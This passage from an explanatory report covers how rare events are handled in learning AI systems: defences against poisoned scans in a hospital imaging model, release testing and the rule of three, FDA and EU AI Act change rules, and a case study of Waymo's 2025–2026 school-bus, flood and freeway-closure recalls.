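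A scan leaves quarantine after independent confirmation, meaning evidence that the scan's source doesn't control. A second radiologist who reads the same file can catch a wrong label but may not notice that someone has altered the image. A biopsy or a new scan of the patient is better evidence. The hospital could also require a matching case from an unrelated source, but this would be too strict for very rare kinds. If 50 scans a year show 40 new kinds, at least 30 of them appear only once.

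Engineers then limit how much influence any example or source can have. In the earlier weighted average, lowering the maximum weight from 999 to 100 would cut the false scan's share from 5% to 0.9%, but it would also cut the combined share of the ten rare scans from 50% to 9%. Limits per source have a similar drawback, because one specialist centre may supply most of the examples of a rare disease. The hospital could allow that centre a larger share once an outside laboratory has confirmed its cases. Sources that share an owner or a data supplier should count as one.

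The last safeguard is rollback. The hospital needs a saved model from before the bad data entered, along with its detector, thresholds and replay buffer, and a list of the examples used in every later version. If a false scan entered in March and nobody noticed until October, a hospital that kept only last month's model would have no clean version to restore. Restoring the old model stops the immediate harm but also loses everything useful learned since. Engineers should delete the bad source's examples, along with any copies, synthetic variants and written summaries made from them, and then retrain the saved model on the remaining data. The repaired model has to pass the same release tests as any other update.

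## Testing an update and meeting the rules for changing systems

Every new version of the hospital's model has to pass release tests, whether the update teaches it about an implant or removes the effect of poisoned data. These tests quickly reveal common errors, but a new weakness on a finding that appears 100 times a year can stay hidden for months.

### The release procedure, step by step

Engineers start by replaying the original case. They send the saved scan through the whole service, including the file checks and the anomaly detector, because the model may behave differently on its own. If the new version still labels the implant a fracture, the update has failed and they can stop testing. A correct answer proves little, since the model has trained on that scan. If the output varies from run to run, as it does with language-model agents, they need to replay the case many times.

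Engineers then test the model on held-out variants, which are implant scans it hasn't trained on. If they have only five scans, they can train five trial versions, each on a different four, and test each version on the one left out. Five successes would suggest that the training method works on new examples, although the released version will have trained on all five scans. Engineers also need to test lookalikes that call for a different answer, such as real fractures next to metal.

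Engineers next run a regression test to check that the update hasn't broken anything. They keep a library of earlier rare cases, made up of past failures and dangerous findings with the correct answer for each. They rerun these cases and compare the old and new versions case by case, as they do with the detector. Suppose the old version caught 270 of 300 findings and the new one catches 276, including 12 that the old version missed, but misses 6 that the old version caught. If the two versions were equally good, 18 changed results would split at least this unevenly about 24% of the time, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

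Retraining always changes some results by chance, so a rule that no old case may get worse could block most updates. If each of 500 stored cases independently had a 1% chance of going from right to wrong, only about one update in 150 would pass. The hospital could instead forbid new failures on a short list of the most dangerous cases and have a radiologist judge the rest.

Engineers also retest ordinary performance, which requires a large sample. A rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would add 1,000 alarms a year. This rise would be easier to detect in a test of 100,000 archived scans, where alarms would increase from 1,000 to 1,100, than in a test of 1,000 scans, where they would increase from 10 to 11.

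An update that passes then runs silently beside the old version. Both receive the same live scans, but clinicians see only the old version's output. A silent run can reveal a file format that the archive didn't contain, or an alarm rate too high for the reviewers. It also provides labels that the new version's warnings haven't influenced. One month would cover about 83,000 scans but only about eight dangerous findings. To learn more from the run, the hospital can review every scan on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of scans, that takes about seven hours a month at one minute per scan. The review has to be prompt because the new version may have caught a finding that the old version and the clinicians missed. It will not find errors that both versions make.

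A silent run can't show how clinicians respond to the new output. Silent runs are more limited in driving, because the silent software never controls the car. If it would have braked two seconds earlier than the car did, none of the later footage shows the situation it would have faced after braking.

The hospital therefore releases the update in stages, perhaps to one department first. This limits the harm from a rare fault more than it helps to find one. If a fault affects one scan in 10,000 and the new version handles 1% of scans for a week, the fault has about a 2% chance of appearing. If the new version handles 10% of scans for a month, the chance is 57%. Some faults also appear only at larger scale. Waymo's confirmation requests worked when the company had fewer cars but overloaded its remote staff during the San Francisco blackout.

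At every stage, the hospital keeps the old version ready to run, with its own detector and thresholds, and decides in advance what would trigger a rollback. A doubling of alarms in a day is a usable trigger, but a fall in the detection rate takes too long to measure, often months. Rolling back also restores the implant error, so the hospital should keep a temporary rule that sends suspected implants to a radiologist.

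### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the new version catches every dangerous finding in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the findings are independent, the chance of n catches in a row is

(1 − m)^n

The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, which gives the rule of three:

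m ≈ 3/n

The hospital sees 100 dangerous findings a year, so a year without a miss bounds the miss rate at 3%, or three missed findings a year. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 300 findings without a miss, which would take three years at this hospital, or 300 years for a disease that appears once a year.

A single miss raises the requirement considerably.

| Misses in the test | Upper bound after 100 findings | Findings needed for a 1% bound | Years of scans |
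|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 300 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 474 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 630 | 6.3 |

A model also has to be much better than the bound to have a fair chance of passing. A model with a true miss rate of 1% would catch 300 findings in a row only 5% of the time. To pass half the time, it would need a miss rate of about 0.23%. The hospital's present detector, which misses 10%, has about one chance in 38,000 of catching even 100 in a row. For such a detector, it is more realistic to measure the detection rate. If it catches 90 of 100 findings, the true rate is probably between about 82% and 95%, so a year of scans might not reveal a fall of five percentage points.

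The rule also requires the test findings to be independent and typical of future ones, so ten scans of one patient don't count as ten findings. A finding that both the model and the radiologists missed never enters the test, so the bound covers only findings that somebody eventually confirmed.

### Enriched test sets, simulation and reuse

The hospital can avoid a three-year wait by collecting 300 confirmed findings from its archive and from other hospitals. This enriched test set contains far more dangerous scans than ordinary work does, which is fine for measuring the detection rate as long as the mix of findings is right. Suppose small lesions make up 20% of findings in practice but only 5% of the test set, because specialist centres contribute mostly advanced cases. If the model misses 30% of small lesions and 2% of large ones, the results are

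test set: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%

in practice: 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 2% = 7.6%

Engineers can correct for this by weighting each group by its real share. But 5% of 300 findings is only 15 small lesions, too few to measure their miss rate well, so the hospital should collect more examples of them.

Simulation can supply thousands of variations on a rare event, and it lets engineers test a driving system in situations where its actions change what happens next. On a smaller scale, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the Tempe crash. Simulated successes are weaker evidence than simulated failures. If a car passes 10,000 simulated events without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate for events like those in the simulator. But if 5% of real events are unlike anything in the simulator, the car could fail in all of them, which would make its overall failure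 rate about 5%. When a simulated failure occurs and engineers confirm that it is realistic, they can work on a fix and add the case to the regression library.

Any test set gets weaker with repeated use. Suppose engineers try 20 versions on the same 100 findings, each with a true detection rate of 90%. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 95% by luck alone. The rule of three fails in the same way. A version with a true miss rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of a clean run on 100 findings, but if engineers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 62%. To keep the overall risk at 5% over k versions, they have to use a larger bound:

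m ≈ ln(20k) / n

With 20 versions and 100 findings, this gives 6% instead of 3%. Real versions share many errors, so the true effect is usually smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

The hospital should therefore use one set for daily development and lock away another, testing each release candidate on the locked set only once. It should refresh the locked set with part of each year's 100 new findings. If engineers train on a finding from the locked set because the model missed it, that finding can go into the regression library but no longer counts as independent evidence.

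### Change control plans in the United States

Regulators normally authorize a medical device based on tests of one version, and a significant change may require a new application. For software that engineers retrain regularly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Congress added these plans to US device law in 2022. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, the FDA published an earlier version in December 2024 and this one on 18 August 2025.

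The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission.

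Caption Guidance, software that helps users capture ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example of an authorised product with a change control plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and highlighted the manufacturer's use of the plan in its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software. The FDA's conditions for this type of software require manufacturers to state in advance how they will test a future change and which results it must achieve.

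The hospital's supplier might have a plan that allows retraining on scans from new machines, provided that the new version catches at least as many of 300 locked findings as the old one and raises no more false alarms. The supplier could then release an update as soon as it passed. A rare event like the new implant is harder to plan for, because nobody could have described it when the supplier wrote the plan. Retraining to reduce false fracture reports might fit an existing category of change, but adding an output that names the implant might not. The plans therefore help most with rare findings the supplier already knows about.

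### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk AI. This category includes AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment. Credit scoring is on the list, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also mitigate any such feedback loops that remain. The sepsis model had such a loop because it learned from records that its own warnings had altered. The Act doesn't prescribe a method for preventing these loops.

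Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Planned central retraining should also qualify, because Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as one not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. *Recital 128* describes this learning more narrowly, as automatic adaptation of how the system carries out its functions, which sounds like a self-updating model. Like the FDA's similar approach, the exemption works poorly for events that nobody foresaw.

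Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. *Recital 155*, also on the Commission's website, calls this monitoring key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning. The hospital's supplier would therefore follow up missed findings across all its customers. If it had ten customers of the same size, it would see 1,000 dangerous findings a year and could notice a fall in detection far sooner than any one hospital.

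None of this fully applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. These requirements include Article 15. The regulation did not postpone Articles 43 and 72, but in practice they should take effect on the same dates, because they concern only high-risk systems and the regulation also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template that is now voluntary.

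The requirements may also change before they apply to medical software. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited. For AI in factory machinery, the European Union moved the detailed requirements into machinery law, where they are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

If a supplier puts its scan software on the market before August 2028, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once the design changes significantly, though software intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This grace period spares suppliers from reassessing a product that hasn't changed, but it also gives them a reason to put off a major fix. Whether an update ends the grace period depends on which changes count as significant, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report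 from a Brussels think tank on substantial modification, describes the EU as still in the middle of implementing the Act.

### Learning in operation on aircraft

Most of the AI Act's provisions don't apply to aircraft, but the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it describes as a response to the Act and a basis for AI in further areas of aviation. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

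European aviation has no finished set of rules for models that learn in operation. EASA's concept paper, its guidance for machine learning, concentrates on showing before approval that engineers have trained and verified a model properly. A model that changed its own weights in flight would no longer be the one they had verified. In June 2026, EASA put out a new version for comment that adds more advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). Engineers can do the trial and error in a simulator and then freeze the model's weights, so adding reinforcement learning to the guidance doesn't amount to permitting learning in flight.

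An airline that wants its software to learn from a rare event can still record the event, have the manufacturer retrain the model on the ground, and install the new version once it is approved. Changes to an approved aircraft design already need their own approval. This process is slow, but if something goes wrong, investigators know which model was running.

### California's power to restrict fleets

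California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates driverless cars through permits. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, approved on 28 April, that let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather when public safety requires it. If cars handled flooded roads badly, for example, the DMV could keep them off the road in heavy rain until the company had tested a fix, without suspending the whole service.

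Some of the new rules took effect at once, while others take effect later. Companies have until 1 July 2026 to meet the requirements on contact with emergency services, according to Zhou (2026) in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must report system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking, which could help regulators spot a problem before it causes a crash.

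To get a permit for commercial service, a company must first complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure is still consistent with a failure rate as high as one in about 17,000 miles. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a car does no worse would take about 250 million miles without a death. Test miles alone can't show this, and the DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. In the announcement, the mileage requirements apply to stages of the permit process, and there is no mention of a new total for each software version.

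### How often to update

Frequent updates shorten the time during which people are hurt by errors that engineers already know how to fix. One software update can reach every car in a fleet, which is how Waymo carried out its recalls. But a long safety record is evidence only about the version that was in use at the time. If the hospital's supplier releases a new version every month, each version encounters about eight dangerous findings before it is replaced. Even if it catches all eight, its miss rate could be as high as 31%.

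An invented calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an error causes ten missed findings a year and engineers have a fix. With yearly releases, the fix waits six months on average, which costs five findings. With monthly releases, it waits half a month and costs about 0.4. But suppose each release also has a chance p of introducing a serious new fault that causes 20 missed findings before anyone corrects it. Monthly updating means 11 more releases a year, so it costs more when

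11 × 20 × p > 4.6, or p > 2.1%

Monthly releases are therefore better if fewer than about one in 50 introduces such a fault. Supporters of frequent updates can fairly reply that p varies between releases. A small monthly change may be less likely to break something than a year's worth of changes released together, and if it does, the cause is easier to find. Opponents can reply that the hospital doesn't know p, and that its tests are most likely to miss faults that affect only rare cases.

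How much evidence an update destroys depends on what it changes. If the old and new versions give different answers on a share d of dangerous findings, then

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + d

A narrow rule about implants might alter 20 reports in a million, so nearly all the old evidence still applies. Retraining the weights can alter any answer, so the rate at which the old and new versions disagree, d, has to be measured on dangerous findings. Even if the versions agree on all 100 dangerous findings tested, d could still be 3%.

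The hospital can also recover much of its evidence in an afternoon by running the 300 locked findings through the new version, although it can't replay how clinicians responded to the old version's warnings. A driving company can reuse less of its evidence, because recorded miles show what happened when the old software was in control, and the new software might have put the car somewhere else. Frequent retraining is therefore easier to justify for scans than for driving, where a company has to rely more on simulation and a slow release. For the implant, the hospital can avoid most of the trade-off by adding the narrow rule this week and saving the change to the weights for a scheduled release with full tests.

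## A case to judge: robotaxis, school buses and construction zones, 2025–2026

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo responded with new software or tighter limits on where the cars could drive, but similar incidents followed each time. Many of the dates and counts come from recall reports, which a company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, when it finds a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and usually fixes them with software updates, so a recall needn't take them off the road. The company has disclosed little about how its fixes work or how it tested them, so outsiders must infer much of what went wrong.

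### School buses: the first fix

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and past its stop arm while students were getting off. After a media report about the incident, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) said Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

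Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which it deployed widely in mid-September. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, explains the fault. The software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the new predictions could indicate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus. The car then drove on to clear the way. It had begun to respond correctly to the bus, so the failure was in how it acted. Waymo's tests before the release also missed the fault, but the filing doesn't describe those tests.

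The first event that Waymo links to this fault also happened on 22 September. In October, engineers identified the cause while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. In the eight weeks from the first event to the end of the rollout, the cars received 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault, the last on 14 November.

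In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this area. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the Austin Independent School District called the updates "clearly not working as intended". The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children travel to and from school. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it would do so. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district said that Waymo disagreed with its assessment of the risk and declined.

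The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles but added no new fix, because its remedy was the update Waymo had finished installing in November. Philip Koopman, the autonomous vehicle expert who called for earthquake tests after the San Francisco outage, counts the update and the recall as two failed attempts, but the filing documents only one.

### A second problem with the lights

Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported that Waymo tested its software in December using the Austin district's own buses. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, quotes Waymo describing the work as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". That suggests the cars also had trouble recognising when a bus's signals were active, which the faulty predictions wouldn't explain. Koopman also observes that in many videos the cars never visibly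 slowed, whereas Waymo's filing describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then drove on.

If there were two faults, the November update may have fixed the one Waymo identified and left much of the other. Waymo hasn't explained what it learned from the session or when its cars first ran a model trained on the data. The violations continued into January, but that doesn't show that the training failed, since the cars may not yet have had the new model.

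On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

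The car detected a possibly dangerous situation, stopped and referred the case to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't explain the mistake. Seeing other cars drive past might have misled the assistant, or the assistant might have been used to buses with their signals off, but both explanations are guesses.

Whatever the cause, one answer was enough to let the car go. If driving past active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%, the same threshold as for the hospital's reviews. If that chance is 50% before the question and assistants answer wrongly 1% of the time, a "No" lowers it only to 1%, ten times the threshold. A second "No" from someone who makes independent mistakes would lower it to about 0.01%. A wrong "Yes" causes only a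 short delay, so a single "Yes" could be enough to keep the car waiting.

A wrong answer could also harm later training. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it uses its assistants' answers as training labels. If it does, this answer would have labelled an active school bus as inactive. Two days later, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route.

### Counting the school-bus violations

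Published counts of the violations differ because they cover different places, dates and kinds of event. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) gives the Atlanta figure, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* gives one of the Austin figures.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo links to the August fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | NHTSA |
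| 6 | Atlanta cases from May to 11 November 2025 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| 19 | Austin cases in the school year, as cited on 24 November 2025 | Topka |
| 20 | Austin cases by 5 December 2025 | CBS News |
| 24 | Austin cases by mid-January 2026 | Ekbatani |

By late November, Austin and Atlanta had reported 25 cases, about twice Waymo's count of 12. The other cases either led to no citation or weren't ones Waymo linked to the August release. If any of the Atlanta cases happened between May and 20 August, that release can't have caused them.

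Austin's count rose by five between late November and mid-January. Excluding holidays, the district had about 1.4 cases per school week before that period and about one per week during it. Five cases are too few to show whether the fix helped, because the true rate could have fallen by three quarters or risen by more than half.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Most of the cases in the table happened before then, so NHTSA must be counting some that aren't in it, from later dates, other places, or both.

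Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is the best evidence that its cars have improved, because at one case a week, Austin alone would have added nearly 20 in the school weeks since then. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, so the absence of citations doesn't prove the cars always stopped. If both statements are right, many of the later violations probably happened between mid-November 2025 and March 2026, after Waymo had described its cars as better than human drivers.

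The number of vehicles also varies. NHTSA estimated 2,000 when it opened its first investigation, and Waymo's recall covered 3,067. The new investigation covers 2,895, the number of cars that received the update according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has publicly explained why this is lower than 3,067, but the difference is too small to matter in judging whether the fix worked.

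### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going.

Detection worked, but the car did not stop when it should have. Slowing gently is a sensible first response to an uncertain hazard, as in the Tempe example, because it leaves time for a better look. But the car also needs a rule for what to do if the hazard is still there when it arrives.

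On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to limit driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It decided on a recall four days later and filed it on 6 May for 3,791 vehicles, while it was still developing a permanent fix.

Like the explicit rule for the hospital's implant, such a restriction is quick to apply but works only where somebody has predicted the danger. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Atlanta and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits may have failed because they covered only faster roads, or because water collected where the weather controls and maps didn't show a risk. In either case, the limits were meant to keep cars away from likely floods and hadn't trained them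 to stop at an unexpected one.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had trouble with road closures long before it offered the public driverless freeway rides. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a car that pulled over in an area blocked by cones near a Highway 101 on-ramp. Other vehicles followed it into the closure, and six Waymo cars got stuck. They couldn't leave by the freeway because at the time Waymo used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver.

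Freeway service for the public began in November 2025. The main events of 2026 were as follows.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
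| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280; Waymo tightens its limits around freeway closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the source for the spring events and covers 3,871 vehicles. The flood recall covers a different group of cars, so its similar figure of 3,791 is not a misprint.

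In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs, which was a detection failure. The Bay Area events are harder to classify because, according to Waymo's filing, the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If a car swerved between cones to avoid something else, it may have detected the cones and still responded wrongly.

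The June update addressed both possibilities. Waymo said it improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more once a car had entered a zone. Waymo began returning cars to freeways nine days after the first installations. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, dates the return to late July. Both dates may be right if Waymo began with limited driving in June and expanded the service a month later, but Waymo didn't say so in its filing.

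*Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) reports that 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October onwards, including the three on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November. If the Burlingame entries were separate from those on 9 November, and Waymo's 11 include both, more than half of the 11 happened within five days.

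It isn't clear whether the June update reduced the risk. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in roughly six weeks from 1 October. By the second period, its recalls covered about 4,500 cars, up from 3,871, and it had added freeway service in Miami and Austin. It had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. A fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars encountered in each period, which Waymo hasn't published.

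The entries also aren't independent. Twelve of the 13 in spring happened on two days, five in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. All the cars run similar software, so a closure that misleads one can mislead the next. Quickly warning the rest of the fleet after the first entry might have prevented several others. That would be a faster kind of learning than retraining, since it only requires marking the closure on a shared map. Waymo's changes to how it identifies planned closures may include something like this, but its filings don't describe them in enough detail to tell.

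The autumn events point to a failure in updating or testing. Waymo knew about the problem and had a fix, but the fix didn't cover enough of the closures its cars later met. A shortage of examples seems a less likely cause, because Waymo's own dataset of unusual driving scenes already had a category for construction and a rule for finding route changes forced by closures. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company attributed the latest entries to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy.

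The same article describes Waymo's other November recall. At an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, a Waymo car followed the officer's instructions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view and the car had a collision. Waymo had already finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November.

The incident on Interstate 280 also involved instructions from police. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes with its lights on to hold back the vehicles behind it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* of being confused by one at first but staying behind the patrol car anyway. The Waymo car tried to pass, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A driver can respond safely without knowing what a traffic break is, and a cautious default for unfamiliar police behaviour would have worked better for the car than a rule for each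 manoeuvre.

### Waymo's safety record and its critics

Waymo's defence rests mainly on its overall safety record. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites the company's claim of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo also states the second figure as "twelve times fewer". NPR adds that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. By November 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

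Waymo's crash rate also seems to be improving. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling.

This record is important evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about school buses or closed lanes, which make up a tiny share of all miles. A car can have a much lower crash rate than a human driver and still be worse at stopping for a bus, just as a model can be 99.99% accurate and miss every dangerous scan. The record also comes largely from older software. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the school-bus fault. Koopman makes the same objection to relying on accumulated miles. He also speculates that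 a move to end-to-end machine learning caused the problem, but Waymo mentions only a change in how the software made predictions in its filing.

Waymo also points out that nobody was hurt, and it reported no collisions linked to the school-bus fault or in the recent freeway entries. The cars' ability to avoid people and objects may be part of the reason. But 11 entries without a collision are consistent with a collision risk as high as 24% per entry, even if the entries were independent. The risk to a road worker could be far lower, but 11 entries are too few to show it.

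Waymo was running over half a million trips a week, so 11 entries into construction zones in six weeks come to about one for every 270,000 trips. Most trips don't use a freeway, however, so the rate per closure must be much higher. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* objects that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways and that Waymo's service wasn't ready for them. The objection is fair even though the failures were rare, because Waymo could have expected its cars to meet closures regularly from the first week of freeway service.

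Under the stricter standard Koopman proposes, a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, and a company should keep its cars out of any situation where they fall short. He argues that Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, until it had a proven fix.

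He argues that Waymo's cars were worse than people at stopping for school buses by comparing 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. The comparison exaggerates the gap because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars imply 1,000 miles a week per car, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Adjusting for this would leave the Waymo cars about three times worse. Even this rough estimate doesn't support the company's claim that its cars were better than human drivers during those months.

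Another of Koopman's comparisons is weaker. He repeats an Austin school police official's statement that about 98% of people who received a citation didn't receive a second, and takes this as a sign that people learn from their mistakes. But if only about 1% of drivers receive a citation in a school term, about 99% of those cited would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing.

The dispute over Austin's request is harder to settle. Moving eight hours of trips a day to human drivers could also lead to injuries if Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. This argument is weaker against narrower limits. Koopman suggests keeping the cars away from scheduled bus stops at pick-up times, or having them treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. On 12 January, the second rule would have kept the car waiting without needing an answer from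 Michigan. The rule would need an exception for parked buses, because cars could otherwise wait behind an empty one for hours. But an unnecessary wait does little harm, and Waymo had known about the problem for months.

California's DMV chose a limit of this narrower kind. Its order covers only freeways, so the cars can still carry passengers on other streets. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states as well, though it continues to test there with specialists behind the wheel. By 25 November, it had not announced a return to freeway service.

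Before it lifts the order, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A small test won't provide that evidence. If a car wrongly enters one closure in 1,000, a test with 300 closures has only a 26% chance of revealing the fault, while a fleet that meets 2,000 closures a week would enter about two a week. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied closures without an entry to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Testing with specialists on board is a good way to collect this data because a person can take over before a car reaches the workers, but Waymo would have to count each such takeover as a failure.
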